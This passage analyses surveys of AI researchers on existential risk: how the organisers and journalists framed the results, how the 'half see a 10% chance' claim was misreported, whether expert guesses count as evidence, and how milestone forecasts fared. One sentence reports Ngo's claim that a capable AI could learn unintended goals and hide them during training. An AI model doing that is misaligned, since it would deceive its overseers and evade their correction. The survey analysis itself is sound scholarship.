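The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. AI Impacts' extinction questions also cover disempowerment and loss of control, which are separate rows here. The last three rows add up to 8.4%, or less if some answers were counted in more than one row. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might be counted under "malicious use", even if she thinks the virus would kill everyone. Still, however the answers are counted, most people named something more ordinary. One respondent in the malicious use category wrote that they were worried about what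 people would do with much stupider AI, and not at all about rogue superintelligence.

Karanam, writing for the UCL team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned. The survey question can't support that conclusion because it records only each respondent's greatest worry. A researcher who worries more about something else may still be concerned about existential risk.

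The team also asked respondents to tick as many harms as they liked from a list. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. Yet only 8.8% named misinformation as their greatest worry, and 4.0% named privacy. Similarly, although only 3.4% named existential risk, a much larger share could take it seriously. The 3.4% is also compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 1 in 20 and still worry more about misinformation.

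The UCL survey shows that these researchers rarely thought of existential risk first when nobody had brought it up. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

The objections to AI Impacts also apply here. The UCL team works on responsible innovation and public participation, and researchers who care about present-day social harms may have been more willing to answer its questions without pay. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. About 95% of the people they invited did not finish the survey.

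## How the results were read, and what they are evidence of

The people who ran these surveys summarised them in very different tones. In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues write that researchers showed "significant optimism" about how HLMI will affect society. AI Impacts reports a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and adds that many respondents were "substantially more concerned". Michael and colleagues call the 36% of NLP researchers who found an AI catastrophe plausible "a substantial minority".

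### How much of the difference is emphasis

Each description fits the survey's results, but so would one with a different tone.

| Survey | Organisers' description | Result behind it | Another accurate description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey | "Significant optimism" | Average score of 0.59, where 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good" | At least half of respondents gave an outcome like human extinction a chance of 2% or more |
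| 2022 AI Impacts survey | Many were "substantially more concerned" than the median | 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | Most respondents gave it less than a 10% chance |
| NLP survey | "A substantial minority" | 36% agreed that a catastrophe was plausible | Nearly two thirds of those who took a side disagreed |

Applying each team's measure to the other team's answers helps separate differences in the data from differences in emphasis. On the scale that Zhang and colleagues used, the 2022 answers score about 0.29, which is half the 2019 score but still above zero, so by their standard the 2022 respondents were also optimistic. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. But their median was 2%, so at least half of their respondents gave it 2% or less, and the share who gave it 10% or more was probably well below the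 48% that AI Impacts found.

The 2019 answers were therefore milder, but the contrast between optimism and concern comes mostly from the choice of measure. In an average score, the chance of a good outcome offsets the chance of a bad one, while the share of people above 10% depends only on the chance they give to an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who gives an 80% chance to an extremely good outcome and 20% to an extremely bad one scores (2 × 0.8) − (2 × 0.2), or 1.2, which is twice the 2019 average. AI Impacts would still count her among the substantially more concerned, because her 20% is above the 10% threshold.

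"Significant" could also mislead readers in a paper full of statistical tests. The p-value that Zhang and colleagues report beside the 0.59 is for its difference from the 2016 score, and that difference was not significant. They presumably meant "considerable", which is a strong word for a score a little over halfway from neutral to "on balance good". The phrase they use in the body of the paper, "net positive outlook", fits better.

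AI Impacts' summary is more balanced than the phrase about concern suggests, because AI Impacts reports in the next sentence that 25% of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance. Katja Grace's announcement of 4 August 2022, which Stein-Perlman (2022) reposted as *2022 AI expert survey results*, has the more striking line "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". The two numbers are the medians for the general and control versions of the extinction question, although they look like a range for a single estimate.

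Grace found it most interesting that both of these medians were "very high". She took them as a sign that people who had chosen "extremely bad" in the older question were not just exaggerating ordinary disasters. She was less sure of this by the time she wrote AI Impacts' FAQ.

Michael and colleagues chose their labels consistently. They also call the 30% who expected funding and jobs in NLP to halve within ten years a substantial minority, and 57% and 58% "narrow majorities". They describe their results as "descriptive, not prescriptive" because a majority vote can't resolve the issues. Their one practical conclusion from the 36% is that the field may need to discuss catastrophic risks more deeply. This is consistent with the disclaimer, because a field has reason to discuss a danger if a third of its members take it seriously and the stakes are extremely high, whichever side is right.

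### What the overviews of 2022 cited

Two introductions to existential risk, both written in 2022 for machine learning researchers, cite the surveys near the start but use different figures for different purposes.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika explain how to apply methods from safety engineering to AI. They write that existential risk from AI is "often thought low probability", with some estimates "in the single digits over the next century". Their sources are the published version of the 2016 survey and a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The paper first appeared in June 2022, before AI Impacts published its new results.

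The survey supports "single digits", since the 2016 median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, but it doesn't support "over the next century", because the question had no deadline and assumed HLMI would exist. Someone who expected HLMI in 200 years could have answered 5% and still thought the risk over the next century was close to zero.

The mistake has little effect on the argument, because Hendrycks and Mazeika want to show that a risk can deserve study even if it is improbable. They compare it to the COVID-19 pandemic, which was a rare event that people would have been wrong to ignore. Later they introduce a measure of reliability, the number of "nines". If a system has a probability *p* of avoiding failure, its number of nines is

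*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A system that works 99.99% of the time has four nines of reliability. A 5% chance of catastrophe corresponds to only about 1.3 nines. Most products can be reliable enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this isn't true of existential risks, because humanity can't recover from even one failure. On this view, a single-digit percentage estimate of the risk is not reassuring.

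Grace called medians of 5% and 10% very high, while Hendrycks and Mazeika presented single-digit estimates as low. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a 5% chance is low if one is trying to predict whether an event will happen, but very high when the event is the end of humanity.

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) cites the 2022 AI Impacts survey for its median estimate of when AI will outperform humans at all tasks, which was 2059. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, uses this date to answer readers who think AGI is "too far away to be worth thinking about", and adds that the answers were sensitive to the wording of the question. Both this version and one from December 2022, which he wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, use the surveys only for their dates, not for the probability of a catastrophe.

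The 2059 date is the year when the average of the probability curves that AI Impacts fitted to researchers' answers reached 50%. Calling it a "median estimate" is slightly misleading, because it isn't the middle researcher's date. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of existing by 2045. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2045, although the middle researcher thinks HLMI probably won't exist by then.

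Ngo's point, that a fair chance of AGI within a few decades makes it worth thinking about now, holds whether the halfway year is 2059 or 2080. A critic could object that the same survey produced a much later date, 2164, for the automation of every occupation. Ngo bases his case for the danger itself on how developers train neural networks, not on the survey. He claims that a capable system could learn goals its developers didn't intend and hide them during training.

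### The claim that half of researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

Journalists made much more use of the probability of catastrophe. AI Impacts lists nine articles and interviews from 2023 that cite its 2022 survey. Five are from *The New York Times*, including an essay by the historian Yuval Harari and co-authors, and the others are from Bloomberg, Vox, *The Economist* and Politico. An especially popular claim that year was that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Techdirt attacked this claim as a stretch.

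Three questions in the 2022 survey could be the source.

| Question | Answers | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 48% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | Less than half |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | Half |

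The claim most closely resembles the second question, but it is false for that question. The median was 5%, so fewer than half of the 149 respondents answered 10% or more. A writer can get "half" from the other two questions only by leaving something out. Using the first means rounding up 48% and treating extinction as the whole category, when it was only an example. For the third, "half" is exactly right, but the question was about outcomes caused by a loss of control, and those included disempowerment.

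"AI researchers" is the least accurate part of the claim, because it applies the answers of a minority of the people who published at two conferences to the whole field. Mentioning that the survey had more than 700 respondents makes the claim sound better supported than it is. There were 738, but if the 10% comes from the question about loss of control, "half" means 81 people.

The "10% or more" figure is correct but easy to misreport. It describes how likely people thought an outcome was, and "half" describes how many people thought so. Swapping the two produces the claim that 10% of researchers believe AI will cause extinction, which none of the questions measured. It is also wrong to write that half of researchers *believe* AI will wipe out humanity, because someone who gives an outcome a 10% chance doesn't believe it will happen.

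An accurate version is that 48% of the machine learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. A newspaper that wants something shorter would be safer to cite a lower chance than to drop the qualifications. On each of the three questions, at least half of those who answered gave a chance of 5% or more.

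The popular claim became more accurate over time. In the December 2024 survey, about 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher, across all versions of the question. A writer who repeated the claim today would be right about "half" and "10%", but would still need to mention disempowerment and say who answered.

Even an accurate version of the claim describes only one side of the distribution. The same 559 responses also support the headline "Most AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe below 10%", which is equally true and also vague about who the researchers are.

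### Whether the guesses are evidence about the risk

A reader called Munn, commenting on Stein-Perlman's repost, welcomed the increased support for safety research and reasoned that if AI researchers believe such research is important, "then it probably is". Many people who quote the surveys make the same inference without stating it. It assumes that what researchers believe about the danger depends on how dangerous AI really is.

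One good reason to doubt this is that nobody has a tested method for estimating the chance that a new technology will end humanity. Weather forecasters can correct their habits because they learn each day whether it rained, but a researcher who says 5% has never received feedback on a question of this kind. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace reports a strong form of the objection, that even experts have "no valid technical basis" for predictions about the future of AI.

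Another reason is that the respondents disagree too much for most of them to be right. Suppose there is one correct probability for an extremely bad outcome. The respondents' average error is smallest if that probability is the median answer, 5%. The mean answer was 14%, so averaged over all respondents, the overestimates must exceed the underestimates by 9 points. The quarter who answered 0% are each 5 points too low, so the underestimates average at least 0.25 × 5, or 1.25 points. The overestimates must then average at least 10.25 points, which makes the average error at least 10.25 + 1.25, or 11.5 points. Even in this most favourable case, the average error is more than twice the correct probability.

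Grace accepts that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate, but points out that their combined judgement could still be good. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and the middle guess can be very accurate. This works only if the errors are mostly independent. Machine learning researchers read the same papers, work on the same kinds of systems and follow the same news, so they could easily share a mistake, in either direction, that surveying more of them would not correct.

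The answers also depend on how the question is asked, as the HLMI forecasts showed. Experts in a subject may not be good at forecasting it, a caution that Zhang and colleagues support with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on expert political judgement. A catastrophe would also depend on what governments, companies and armies did with AI, and a specialist in training neural networks may know no more about that than anyone else.

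The more important of Grace's two replies in the FAQ is that the surveys refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If true, that claim would have been a strong reason for reassurance.

This reply doesn't assume that researchers forecast well or that the sample was representative. In 2022, about 268 people (48% of 559) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 authors, so even if all the others thought the risk was negligible, about 6% of those contacted would still disagree. The low response rate is therefore no longer an objection, though anyone who doubts that the respondents meant what they wrote can still reject this reply.

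The reply also implies that if a complete lack of worry among researchers would have been evidence of safety, then the worry the surveys found must be at least some evidence of danger. Both sides tend to overlook this. The two results don't have to be equally strong evidence, though.

Take a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She expects many researchers to be worried with a probability of 90% if it is dangerous. If it isn't, she still puts the probability at 60%, because films, famous authors and colleagues could worry them anyway. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, finding many worried researchers should raise her estimate to

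(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%

Finding hardly any should lower it to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 3%

These numbers are invented, but they show how Grace could be right that general unconcern would have been very reassuring, even if the concern the surveys found is only slightly alarming. The size of the update depends on how much more likely researchers are to worry if the danger is real than if it isn't. A sceptic who thinks researchers' opinions have nothing to do with the facts would put the chance of their worrying at 60% in either case, and the survey would then leave her estimate at 10%. To be consistent, she would also have to give up the argument that AI must be safe because the experts are calm.

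Grace also replies that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, whether or not it writes the numbers down. She agrees that good quantitative models would be better, but argues that where none exist, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

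That is a good argument for asking researchers, but a weaker one for relying on their numbers. An official who doesn't use a survey median could turn to a detailed study of how a particular kind of system might fail, or to the judgement of people with a proven forecasting record, rather than to a hunch. Grace doesn't claim much more than this herself. She calls the answers rough estimates, and thinks urgent, more careful analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the exact figures.

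### How the forecasts of milestones turned out

Some of the surveys' predictions can also be checked within a few years. In 2016 and 2019, respondents estimated when AI would reach particular milestones, such as beating the best players at a video game. Zhang and colleagues compared these forecasts with what had happened by 1 January 2022.

They did this by working out how many milestones the respondents' probabilities implied would happen. If forecasters give each of ten milestones a 30% chance of happening by some date, they should expect three to happen, even though they can't tell which. The 2016 forecasts implied 3.92 milestones by January 2022 (95% interval 1 to 7), and two had happened. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65 (interval 0 to 4), and one had happened.

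In both cases there was less progress than the forecasts implied, but the differences were not statistically significant. If the milestones were independent and each fairly unlikely, then with 3.92 expected, two or fewer would happen about a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the respondents forecast well, because the interval ran from 1 to 7 and any number of milestones in that range would have passed the same test.

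The count may also be a little unfair to the 2016 respondents. They estimated when a milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted milestones that somebody had achieved and made public. In 2021, a lab might have been able to build an AI that beat everyone at a particular game but had no reason to do so. The 2019 survey avoided this problem by asking about public achievement.

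The individual milestones show larger errors than the totals.

| Milestone | Date for a 50% chance, 2016 survey | Date for a 50% chance, 2019 survey | Status in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker | Mid-2021 | Already achieved | Achieved, July 2019 |
| Beat the human benchmark on Atari games | Late 2033 | 2024 | Achieved, March 2020 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2022 | Not counted as achieved |
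| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 | 2034 | Not counted as achieved |

The Atari result came more than 13 years before the date by which the 2016 respondents gave it a 50% chance. The 2019 respondents' date was about four years too late, although most of them answered only five or six months before the result appeared. Angry Birds, which both groups expected AI to master first, was still not on the list of achievements. The respondents were therefore roughly right about the amount of progress but often wrong about which tasks it would come in.

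The early achievements in poker and Atari do not show that researchers generally underestimate the pace of progress. A milestone forecast for 2033 can be on a list of achievements in 2022 only if it came early. Any milestones that will arrive later than forecast are not yet on the list, so the errors visible in 2022 are mostly forecasts that were too late.

Forecasts for specific tasks also changed a great deal in three years. Respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys, even though they were asked about public achievement, which is harder than feasibility. The date for writing a bestseller moved about 25 years earlier, and the date for doing well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the change for the bestseller. Only about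 36 people on average forecast each milestone, so some of these shifts could be due to chance.

Over the same period, the combined date for HLMI moved only from 2058 to 2060. If researchers had based that date on the tasks machines still had to master, we would expect it to have come closer too. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's dates for milestones and their dates for HLMI. People seem to make the two kinds of forecast in different ways, so a good record on milestones would be little reason to trust their dates for HLMI.

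The January 2022 count is now almost five years old and predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts have been since. Zhang and colleagues planned to score more forecasts as milestones were reached, and to check whether people who predicted milestones well gave different dates for HLMI. In later surveys, the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, an indirect hint that researchers felt progress had been faster than they forecast.

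Estimates of the chance of extinction can't be scored this way. The question about extremely bad outcomes has no deadline, so those who answered 0% can never be proved right, and if humanity died out, there might be nobody left to score the other answers. Even a century of safety would barely help to choose between a researcher who had said 0% for that century and one who had said 5%, because the second would also have put the chance of safety at 95%.
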